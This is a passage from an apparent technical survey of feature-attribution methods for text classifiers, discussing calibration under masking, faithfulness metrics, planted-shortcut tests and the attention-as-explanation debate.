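The second term is exactly the margin that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far bounded quantities stray above their average, gives for a single observation of a quantity between 0 and 4. Averaging over many observations would shrink the margin, but a local explanation concerns only one input.

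A bound on the average distortion is more useful, and for SHAP it takes only a few steps. Attributions of this kind are linear in the masked outputs, and Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, use this to bound how far changes in the outputs can carry over into the scores. Each SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between two masked outputs. If those outputs are off by $a$ and $b$, the squared error of the difference is at most $2a^2 + 2b^2$. Pinsker's inequality, which relates $D_{\text{KL}}$ to ordinary differences in probability, limits the average of $a^2$ and of $b^2$ to half the calibration error each. Hence

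$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \phi(X) - \phi^*(X) \rVert_2^2\right] \le 2\,\text{CE}_{\text{KL}}^{\max}.$$

Calibration under masking does limit the distortion of explanations on average. With a maximum error of 0.262, a typical score could still be off by about 0.72. With a maximum error of 0.008, the limit falls to about 0.13, which is still large for a review whose thirty words share a total of 0.45.

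### A separate temperature for each share of masked features

ReCalX, the method that Decker and colleagues propose, extends temperature scaling to masked inputs.

1. Divide the possible shares of masked features into equal ranges, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. For each range, take labelled validation examples and mask random features of each one, so that the share masked falls in that range. The experiments used 200 examples with ten masks each.
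3. Fit the temperature that makes the true labels of these masked examples most probable.
4. When LIME or SHAP queries the model, divide the logits by the temperature for the share of features masked in that query.

Like ordinary temperature scaling, ReCalX leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Multiplying the logits by the temperature reverses the scaling, so the outputs carry as much information about the label as before.

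The attributions can still change considerably. In the earlier SHAP example of "not good", the probability of "positive" was 0.4 with only "not" visible and 0.9 with only "good" visible. Suppose ReCalX finds a temperature of 2 for half-masked reviews and leaves the other outputs unchanged. Then 0.4 becomes 0.45 and 0.9 becomes 0.75. The score for "not" moves from $-0.45$ to $-0.35$. The score for "good" moves from $+0.05$ to $-0.05$, so the word now counts against "positive" even though the classifier's predictions are the same.

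Decker and colleagues measured calibration error on image classifiers, setting masked regions to zero, and on networks for tabular data, replacing masked values with the average. The table shows the largest error at any level of masking for five of the sixteen combinations they report in full.

| Model and data | Uncalibrated | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet photographs | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
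| ResNet50, ImageNet photographs | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| SigLIP, ImageNet photographs | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Simple network, electricity data | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| Tabular ResNet, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

For scale, a two-class model that predicts with 0.9 confidence and is right 80% of the time has an error of 0.044 on this measure. ReCalX reduced the largest error in all sixteen combinations. The reduction was more than 80% for every image model, but only 7% for the tabular ResNet on credit data.

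Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on complete inputs, raised the largest error for the vision transformer and in seven of the eight tabular combinations. This can happen when a model is underconfident on complete inputs. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which makes every output more confident, including those on masked inputs that were already overconfident. Calibrating a model in the usual way may therefore make it less suitable for SHAP.

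The error usually grew with the share of features masked, but ResNet50 was worst when few were masked, so no single correction would suit every model. (These figures pool all masks of similar size. The error for one particular set of features, which is what the bounds require, may be higher.)

Adjusting the temperature also can't change which class the model ranks first. In the brain scan example, once masking has flipped the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", ReCalX can lower the model's confidence in "healthy", but it can't change the prediction back to "tumour".

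### Better explanations of what?

The purpose of lowering calibration error under masking is to improve explanations. To test whether explanations improved, Decker and colleagues ranked features by their average SHAP scores over 1,000 examples, then retrained the model without the highest-ranked ones. On the electricity data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% when the ranking came from ReCalX and by 24% when it came from the original model. Rankings from ReCalX also did better on the other tabular datasets wherever the two rankings differed.

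This is good evidence that ReCalX finds features that matter for predicting the label. It is weaker evidence about what the original model relied on, because the test trains a new model. If two columns of a table contain the same information and the original model used only one, a model retrained without that column can use the other, and the loss will hardly rise.

The earlier version of the work used two other tests, both on photographs. The rank correlation between SHAP scores and maps of where people looked for evidence rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for DenseNet and from 0.126 to 0.172 for a vision transformer. LIME's improvements were smaller. For both methods, slightly more of the positive scores fell on the labelled object. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* treats these measures as proxies for highlighting informative features, but agreement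 with people shows only that an explanation is plausible.

Explanations also became more stable, though a stable explanation can still be wrong. Decker and colleagues changed photographs very slightly and measured how much the attributions moved. For DenseNet and SHAP, the largest movement fell from 2.65 to 1.54 on their scale.

All these tests face a difficulty of principle, because the ideal attribution $\phi^*$ doesn't describe the same thing as an attribution computed from the classifier's raw output. If a classifier outputs 0.99 on a nearly empty text, an attribution computed from that number accurately describes the classifier, including its strange behaviour. The ideal attribution describes how the visible words bear on the true label, given the classifier's output on them. The correction may therefore hide the behaviour that someone auditing the classifier is looking for. Evidence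 about the true label is closer to what someone needs when adjusting the classifier's confidence.

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, transforms the logits of a masked input from $z$ to $Wz + b$. It fits the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that the result predicts the class the model chose on the complete input, without using true labels. The corrected probability therefore estimates the model's prediction on the complete input, which is closer to faithfulness than ReCalX's target. Unlike a temperature, this transformation can also restore "tumour" to first place. But if the model is wrong on the complete input, MCal fits the masked outputs to that wrong class.

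### The evidence on text

None of the experiments with ReCalX used text, and the earlier version lists natural language as future work. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber had already tried ordinary calibration on text in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018). They scored words in film reviews by deleting them one at a time and recording the fall in confidence. Temperature scaling changed the highlights little, and they concluded that calibration is insufficient.

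With two classes, dividing all logits by one number can't change which deletion lowers the confidence most, so the ranking of the words in this test was bound to stay the same. ReCalX would not change it either, because each shortened review lacks the same share of its words and so would get the same temperature. Separate temperatures can reorder words only in methods such as LIME and SHAP, which combine outputs from lightly and heavily masked texts. The negative result therefore counts against ordinary temperature scaling for this one kind of attribution, but ReCalX remains untested.

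Wallace and colleagues had more success when they replaced confidence with conformity, the share of the most similar training examples, judged by the network's internal representations, that belong to the predicted class. They wrote 66 positive sentences containing phrases like "terribly wonderful" and ranked the words in each from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" rose from 1.68, close to the most negative word, with ordinary confidence to 7.9 with conformity. A different measure of uncertainty can therefore change word scores a great deal, although the new scores describe a nearest-neighbour classifier rather than the original one.

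MCal provides more recent evidence. Sridhar and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, replacing words in medical exam questions with a placeholder and measuring how far this masking shifted the model's overall mix of answers. On MedQA, one of the two question sets, fitting a separate correction for each share of masked words reduced the shift more than a single correction did, which supports the main idea of ReCalX. But they show improved LIME and SHAP explanations only for brain scans, so it remains unclear whether word scores also improve.

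Another approach is to avoid the broken texts that masking words produces. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead uses a language model to rewrite the text fluently, and reports AUROC scores 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME's. If the rewritten texts resemble real ones, the classifier's probabilities for them may need less correction. However, each change then depends on the language model's choice of words.

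### Whether attribution-guided confidence is circular

Ye and Durrett compute their LIME and SHAP scores from RoBERTa's outputs on masked texts. If the model's probabilities for those texts are miscalibrated, they distort the attributions that the calibrator then uses to correct RoBERTa's confidence. On the view that calibration must come first, the method depends on the same kind of probabilities it is meant to correct.

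Applying ReCalX before LIME would address this, but it requires labelled examples, and anyone who has them can also fit a temperature for complete texts. The average level of confidence would then be roughly right before the attributions were used. The attributions could still help identify which of two predictions with the same probability deserves more trust, which is mostly what Ye and Durrett measured. The circularity can therefore be avoided by calibrating the model first, then explaining its predictions, then adjusting individual confidences.

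Defenders of attribution-guided confidence can also reply that many attribution methods don't mask anything. CME uses attention and gradients from the complete text. This avoids broken inputs but not miscalibration, because, as Wallace and colleagues note, gradient scores also depend on the model's confidence. If the two class logits differ by 3 in one review and by 1 in another, and a word has the same effect on the logits in both, its gradient measured on the probability is 4.4 times as large in the second review. A temperature of 2 reduces that ratio to 1.6. Miscalibration can thus distort the comparisons between texts that CME's penalty depends on, even when the words within each text are ranked correctly. Gradients of the logits would avoid this distortion. Integrated gradients has a problem closer to that of masking, since it evaluates the model at points between an all-zero baseline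 and the real text, and these points don't correspond to actual texts.

In Ye and Durrett's case, a better reply is that a calibrator trained on labels can learn to compensate for a consistent bias. Their random forest learns its thresholds for each feature from the data, so if masking doubled every attribution, the thresholds would double too and the predictions would stay the same. LIME also draws its masks in a similar way for every question, so much of the bias may be common to all of them. The calibrator outperformed its control without any recalibration of the masked outputs, which shows that attributions can be useful without calibrating first.

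The reply has limits, because miscalibration doesn't always act like a change of scale. The sceptics' two classifiers gave "good" the same score, $+0.05$, in the review "not good". After the same correction for half-masked text, with a temperature of 2, the scores would be $-0.05$ and $-0.03$. A forest given only the uncorrected scores can't recover that difference. The bias may also change with the text, so a forest that has learned to correct for it on trivia questions may do so wrongly on adversarial ones. To test whether this contributed to the poor transfer that Ye and Durrett found, one could apply ReCalX to RoBERTa, recompute the LIME scores, refit the forest and see whether it transfers better.

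## Do the highlighted words drive the classifier's output?

Lowering a classifier's confidence because it relied on a doubtful word makes sense only if the classifier did rely on that word. Researchers mainly check this by removing the highlighted words and measuring how much the output changes, or by planting artificial words that a model has to rely on and seeing whether an attribution method finds them.

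### What removal tests measure

The two usual measures come from ERASER, a collection of datasets that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020 for testing explanations of text classifiers. Let $p(x)$ be the classifier's confidence on the full text, $p(R)$ the probability of the same class when only the highlighted words $R$ remain, and $p(x \setminus R)$ its probability when those words are gone. Then

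$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R).$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, on this definition, low sufficiency, since the important words alone should nearly preserve the confidence.

Chrysostomou and Aletras use normalised versions in which higher is better for both. They compare each fall in confidence with the fall from blanking out the whole text, which leaves a probability $p(\varnothing)$. As long as none of the falls is negative, their definitions simplify to

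$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus R)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{p(x) - p(R)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels "a fast funny highly enjoyable movie" positive with confidence 0.95, and the explanation highlights "enjoyable". Blanking the whole text lowers the confidence by 0.40, to 0.55. Removing only "enjoyable" lowers it by 0.15, to 0.80, so normalised comprehensiveness is $0.15/0.40 \approx 0.38$. Keeping only "enjoyable" lowers it by 0.10, to 0.85, so normalised sufficiency is $1 - 0.10/0.40 = 0.75$. The word alone supports most of the prediction, but "fast" and "funny" can largely replace it.

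### Scaled attention against random scores

Removing any words at all may lower a classifier's confidence, so Chrysostomou and Aletras included a baseline for comparison that gives every word a random score. They trained a BERT classifier on each of six sentiment datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST), full-length film reviews (IMDB), Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each classifier on its own kind of data and on two others, for 18 combinations in total, and averaged the scores over explanations containing the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

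The table shows normalised comprehensiveness for six of the combinations. DeepLift scores words by how much each neuron's activation differs from its activation on a blank input.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Scaled attention | Attention | DeepLift | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| SST | IMDB | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
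| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Pantry goods | Pantry goods | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Musical instruments | Pantry goods | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Scaled attention beat the random baseline on both measures in all 18 combinations, and no other method outscored it in any of them. The other methods were much less dependable. When the classifier trained on musical instruments was tested on pantry goods, attention and DeepLift scored below random, and gradient times input matched it. DeepLift also scored below random on two of the Amazon datasets without a change of domain.

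The random baseline also explains why faithfulness scores often rose on unfamiliar data, where Chrysostomou and Aletras expected them to drop. For the Yelp classifier, DeepLift's comprehensiveness went from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The random baseline went from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's advantage stayed at 0.04 on all three datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading and recommend judging a method by its margin over random.

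Li and colleagues cite this study to justify using scaled attention in CME. It is good evidence that words with high scaled attention matter to ordinary BERT sentiment classifiers, even on unfamiliar data. But Li and colleagues tested CME on inference, paraphrase and commonsense reasoning, where the answer depends on how two texts relate and the evidence may not be concentrated in a few words. In Sachdeva and colleagues' question-answering tests, scaled attention ranked fourth of five methods on comprehensiveness. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested only normally trained classifiers, not ones trained against their own attributions.

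### When the confidence moves and the words do not

Results from the same removal tests on a CME-trained classifier would be hard to interpret, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both differences in confidence, and CME is meant to change confidence.

Changing a classifier's temperature can change comprehensiveness even though the network's computation stays the same. For example, a two-class classifier's logits might differ by 3 on the full review, by 0.5 without "enjoyable" and by 0 on a blank text. Removing "enjoyable" lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.62, so comprehensiveness is 0.33. At a temperature of 2, the two confidences become 0.82 and 0.56, and comprehensiveness drops to 0.26. The normalised version rises from 0.73 to 0.80, because it divides by the fall in confidence on the blank text, which shrinks proportionally more. The plain version can also rise when the classifier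 is very confident. If the logits differ by 5 before the removal and 3 after it, the same temperature raises comprehensiveness from 0.04 to 0.11.

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, when they removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested LIME and SHAP on eight datasets. Comprehensiveness often fell, and they suggest one reason is that the models became less confident overall, which tends to lower both measures. Some of the changes were abrupt. Removing one layer from Llama 3 8B barely changed its accuracy on a set of yes/no questions (82.1% before, 82.0% after), but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, it was back at 0.342. The scores alone don't show whether the model with one layer removed relied on different words, LIME described it badly,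 or its confidence shifted.

Faithfulness scores can also mislead when they are used to compare models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two linear models. One has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four features, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1 when all four features are present, and each model's weights are a perfect explanation of its output. Removing the features one by one, most important first, lowers the first model's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. It gets the better faithfulness score only because it relies on fewer features.

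In real networks the difference can be large. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest score any ranking of the words could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score relative to the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every possible ranking, so for longer texts they search only the most promising ones.

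They list Chrysostomou and Aletras's study among eleven whose comparisons this problem affects. Scaled attention's advantage over random scores is safer than most of those comparisons, because the rescaling can't change which of two methods scores higher on a single text and model. But a before-and-after test of CME would compare two models, so the rescaling could affect the result. The CME penalty favours uneven attributions on right answers and flat ones on wrong answers. If the classifier actually came to rely on fewer words in some texts and more in others, that alone would change its comprehensiveness.

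### Removal produces texts unlike the training data

Removing "enjoyable" from the example review leaves "a fast funny highly movie". If the classifier's confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of that word or the broken sentence left behind. Broken inputs like this can cause miscalibration, which Decker and colleagues set out to correct for masked inputs.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises the main attempts to separate the two causes. ROAR retrains the model on data with the highlighted content removed, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Like Decker and colleagues' retraining test, it therefore examines a new model, not the original. Chrysostomou and Aletras left ROAR out because they wanted to see how a trained classifier copes with new domains. A later procedure, ROAD, fills the gaps instead of retraining. Its developers had found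 that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class.

A random baseline partly corrects for the damage caused by removing words. It removes as many words as the explanation highlights, but picks them at random, so damage that depends only on the number of missing words affects both scores. But removing "enjoyable" may break a sentence in a way that removing "a" does not, and a random baseline can't correct for that.

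*Noiser* (2025) removes words more softly, using versions of the two measures that blank out random parts of each word's embedding in proportion to the word's score. This uses all the scores and avoids an arbitrary cutoff between highlighted and unhighlighted words. The inputs are still unnatural, because a half-blanked embedding, like an empty one, doesn't represent a real word.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs change the model instead of the test. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring masked words in texts that are masked to any degree, from not at all to completely. Masking a word later to see whether it mattered therefore gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open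 models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The idea also applies to fine-tuning, though they expect weaker guarantees there. Removal tests would be fairer on a BERT classifier fine-tuned partly on masked reviews than on the classifiers researchers have mostly used.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers could check attributions without removing any words if they already knew which words a model relied on. Sarpong and Commey point out that the words people mark as reasons can't be used for this check, because a model may rely on quite different ones. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) devised a way to know in advance which words a model relies on.

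1. They took a dataset of real texts and added 20% more examples, made by inserting invented words into copies of existing texts. The invented words alone decided the label of each new example.
2. They trained one model on this mixture and another on the original data.
3. They tested both on texts that all contained the invented words, with labels that followed the same rule.
4. They computed attributions for the first model and counted how many of the top-scoring words were the planted ones.

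The rule took three forms. In the simplest, one of two invented words determined the label. In the second, that word determined the label only if another invented word was also present. In the third, both words appeared and whichever came first determined the label. For the two-word rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single invented words into some of the real texts without changing their labels, so that one such word on its own did not indicate the label.

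The test is convincing because step 3 confirms that the model used the planted words. On the texts containing them, BERT trained on the mixture was right at least 99.7% of the time for every dataset and rule. The models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. The rest of the text therefore didn't help predict these labels, so the model trained on the mixture must have used the planted words to get nearly all of them right. Its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the rules, so it still resembled a normal classifier.

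The datasets were short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the precision for BERT, the share of top-scoring words that were planted. The first three columns cover the short film-review sentences, and the last gives the worst result across all nine combinations of dataset and rule. The integrated-gradients rows use the logit as the output.

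| Method and settings | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair | Worst of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-marker baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
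| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| LIME, 100 masked texts | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they combine a word's values, one per coordinate, into a single score. Using the length of the vector finds nearly every planted word, while using the average finds fewer than half, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. Reporting that "gradients" passed or failed the test therefore tells readers very little unless the report also says how the values were combined.

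Integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input when it used the usual all-zero baseline. Using a thousand steps along the path instead of a hundred rarely helped, but other settings mattered a good deal. With BERT's mask marker as the baseline, integrated gradients had a precision on the single-word rule of 0.71 for the logit and 0.48 for the probability. LIME was also sensitive to the choice of marker. Its precision on the word-in-context rule was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word marker and 0.62 when it used the mask marker. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's fine-tuning on the task includes the unknown-word marker but not the mask marker. If so, unfamiliar inputs distort attributions as well as the tests of them.

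The ranking of methods also depends on the network. In an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, gradient times input found every planted word under the single-word rule on all three datasets. The length of the gradient, which was almost perfect for BERT, found only about half of the planted words in the LSTM under most of the two-word rules. But gradient times input fell to 0.35 on long film reviews with the word-in-context rule, so a method that passes the easiest version of the test can still fail a slightly harder one.

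The LIME results are the most encouraging for guiding confidence. Ye and Durrett's calibrator uses LIME with about 2,000 masked texts per question, and Bastings and colleagues found little difference between 1,000 and 3,000. With that many, LIME usually located the words that decided BERT's answer, which makes it more believable that the calibrator detects real reliance on names. The successful gradient scores would be less useful for this purpose because they are lengths, which are never negative and so can't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction.

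CME has no such support, because Bastings and colleagues tested neither scaled attention nor SHAP, but their procedure would suit it well. One could plant a shortcut in CME's inference data, train one classifier with the penalty and one without, confirm that both use the shortcut, and compare how often scaled attention identifies it. The comparison wouldn't depend on how far confidence falls, and it would cover CME's tasks and training together.

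Planted words are easier to find than most real evidence because they completely decide the label. Bastings and colleagues also used one training run per model, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable. Still, similar shortcuts occur naturally. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT largely ignores the rest of a film review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) appears to show an example in a negative review that ends with "Rating: 4/10", where one attribution method gave its top score, 0.869, to the "10".

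### Criteria that rank the same explanations in opposite orders

Removal tests and planted-shortcut tests don't always favour the same methods. In Sachdeva and colleagues' comparison, integrated gradients had the highest comprehensiveness, but with its usual baseline it was among the worst at finding planted words in BERT. The tasks differed, which may partly explain the discrepancy. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that criteria can conflict even on a single input to a single model.

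Their example has four features, which we can treat as the words of a short text. The model outputs 1 on the full text. Removing only the first word lowers the output by 0.60, and removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, respectively. The table shows the results for three explanations that each highlight two words.

| Highlighted words | Output with only these | Output without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
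|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Second and third | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Third and fourth | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The second and third words do best on sufficiency, and the third and fourth do best on comprehensiveness. A third criterion, infidelity, measures how far the scores are from the actual changes in output, here the changes from removing one word at a time. Scores of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 do best on infidelity because they match those changes exactly. They highlight the first and second words, the pair that does worst on both of the other criteria. The criteria disagree even for an ordinary model like this one, whose output never rises when a word is removed.

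Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement would not settle such a conflict. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a set of highlighted words has no definite meaning. It could mean that the prediction depends on these words, that these words are enough for the prediction, or that their scores predict what removing them would do. They group eight published criteria along these lines and conclude that anyone choosing among them has to justify the choice by the purpose of the explanation.

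US lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. An applicant whose credit use was misreported would not be prompted to check it.

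Shanklin and colleagues don't discuss confidence, but their approach also applies to it, and the answer depends on the use. If we want to lower the newsgroup classifier's confidence because it relied on the header word "Posting", we are claiming that its output depends on that word. Comprehensiveness is the right kind of test for this claim, and deleting "Posting" is a more direct one.

Sufficiency is a better measure than comprehensiveness if we want to keep a high confidence when the text contains clear evidence. For example, a review might call a film both "enjoyable" and "wonderful", where either word alone would keep the confidence at 0.95. An explanation that highlights only "enjoyable" then has a comprehensiveness of zero, because removing that word doesn't change the confidence. But this happens because the review has more evidence than the classifier needs, which is hardly a reason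 to doubt the prediction.

CME requires more of the scores than sufficiency and comprehensiveness can check. Its penalty uses the sizes of the scores, through the length of the attribution vector, and compares them across texts. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only how the words rank by score within a text. If a method doubled every score in one review and left the other reviews unchanged, neither measure would change, but CME's penalty could. A test of CME's premise should check whether the sizes of the scores match the words' real effects on the classifier's output, as infidelity does.

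Ye and Durrett's calibrator adds up the scores of all words of one type, such as the names in a question. If either "Marie" or "Curie" is enough to identify the person, removing one name at a time has no effect, and an attribution that matches those single effects gives both names zero. Their sum is then zero as well, although the model needs one of the two. A criterion for this use should remove groups of words. One of the eight does so. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets $S$ of a fixed size and compares the fall in output with the sum of the scores in the set:

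$$\text{Corr}_S\Bigl(p(x) - p(x \setminus S),\; \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Bigr)$$

Shapley values split a joint effect between the interacting inputs. This is less of a problem here than in the credit notice, because adding the scores of two interacting words of the same type recovers their joint effect. The effect stays split only when the words have different types.

The differences between criteria also appear in recent language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares attribution methods under soft removal while controlling how much of the text is retained. Some methods identify a small set of words that is enough for the prediction, some identify a broad set whose removal harms the prediction, and some give high scores to so many words that they barely narrow the text down.

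### The attention debate

CME uses scaled attention, so it also falls within an older dispute about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based scores, and that they could often find very different weights that gave the same prediction. If different sets of weights lead to the same output, it is hard to see why the set the network happened to use should count as the explanation.

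Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They trained entire models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. This was possible, but those weights did poorly when used to guide a simpler network. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the weights from ordinary training did help the simpler network, so they contained information about which words matter. On some datasets, though, setting all the weights equal reduced performance only slightly, so attention can't have contributed much there.

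*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still describes the debate as unresolved. The evidence also came mostly from small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, whereas BERT has many layers with several sets of weights in each. The most important part of the debate for CME is the existence of alternative weights, which would explain how Ferreira and colleagues' classifiers could change their attention and still use much the same words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* also mentions a method for deliberately producing deceptive attention weights.

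### Language models since 2025

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, return to attention with a more practical question: can one learn which weights to trust? A language model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and some heads follow the relevant words much better than others. Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a fixed coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a word by the weighted sum of the attention it receives:

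$$a_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\,\alpha_{i,\ell h}$$

They remove random sets of words from each of 2,000 training examples, 32 times per example, and fit the coefficients so that the summed scores predict how the probability of the model's response changes. Scoring a new text then requires no removals.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, averaging the attention over all heads gave poor attributions, especially for Phi. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate LIME-style model to many removals for each text, and better than the length of the gradient, the method that found nearly all the planted words in BERT. So attention does contain information about what drives the output of current models, but extracting it requires learning how much weight to give each head. CME uses attention from one layer and weights it by the gradient,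 without checking the result against actual removals.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to classifiers. First, Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied models that write summaries and answers, where the relevant source text is often a phrase that the model repeats. Second, they trained AT2 to predict the effects of removing words and then evaluated it against those effects, so any weakness in removal tests affects both training and evaluation. They remove words more cleanly than most, by making every layer ignore them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which tests attributions on Llama and Qwen models, still replaces the removed words' embeddings with zeros.

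Tests with known answers are less common for these models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides one based on grammar, in which the form of a verb should depend on its subject. The test uses natural sentences but lacks the verification step that Bastings and colleagues included. A model could use another word to choose the right verb form, in which case a faithful attribution would fail the test.

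Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions to internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, instead of words. They trained a small classifier to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and used three methods (SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input) to attribute its predictions to the features. Then they changed the features one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's output shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful". When the small classifier was a neural network, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But the attributions correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects and did not detectably predict their direction. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of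 them is right.

The low correlations may overstate the problem, because the attributions explained the small classifier while the effects were measured in GPT-2. In a second experiment, which partly avoids this mismatch, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentiment of sentences at known places and checked whether the attributions identified the internal features that responded. The AUROC was 0.792 when they added a phrase with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, but only 0.520, close to guessing, when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. The deletion result is more worrying for Li and colleagues' rule, which is supposed to lower confidence on texts that lack a telling word, like the review about following your dreams.

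## Do the explanations add anything to the confidence score?

An attribution can pick out exactly the words behind a prediction and still be useless for adjusting its confidence. To be useful, it has to help separate right answers from wrong ones among predictions that already have the same confidence. In symbols, for some attributions $a$,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \hat{P} = p,\ A = a) \ne P(\text{right} \mid \hat{P} = p).$$

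Attributions can correlate with accuracy without adding anything to the confidence score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.95 and 100 with confidence 0.60. Large attributions accompany 80 of the more confident predictions and 20 of the less confident ones, but at any given confidence, accuracy doesn't depend on attribution size. Of the 100 predictions with large attributions, $76 + 12 = 88$ are right. Of the 100 with small attributions, only $19 + 48 = 67$ are. Attribution size predicts errors here only because it correlates with confidence.

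Ye and Durrett's calibrator passed a version of this test. Adding attributions improved its ranking of answers over a control that already used the model's top five probabilities. The evidence is much weaker for methods that use attributions during training.

### How confidence gets into the scores

Part of the link between attributions and confidence follows from how attributions are calculated. If a method satisfies completeness, its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. When the baseline output is the same for every text, that total depends only on the confidence and rises with it. Gradients of a probability tend to shrink as confidence rises, because in a two-class model they include the factor $p(1-p)$, which approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 1.

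| Confidence | Total of complete attributions (baseline output 0.5) | Slope $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

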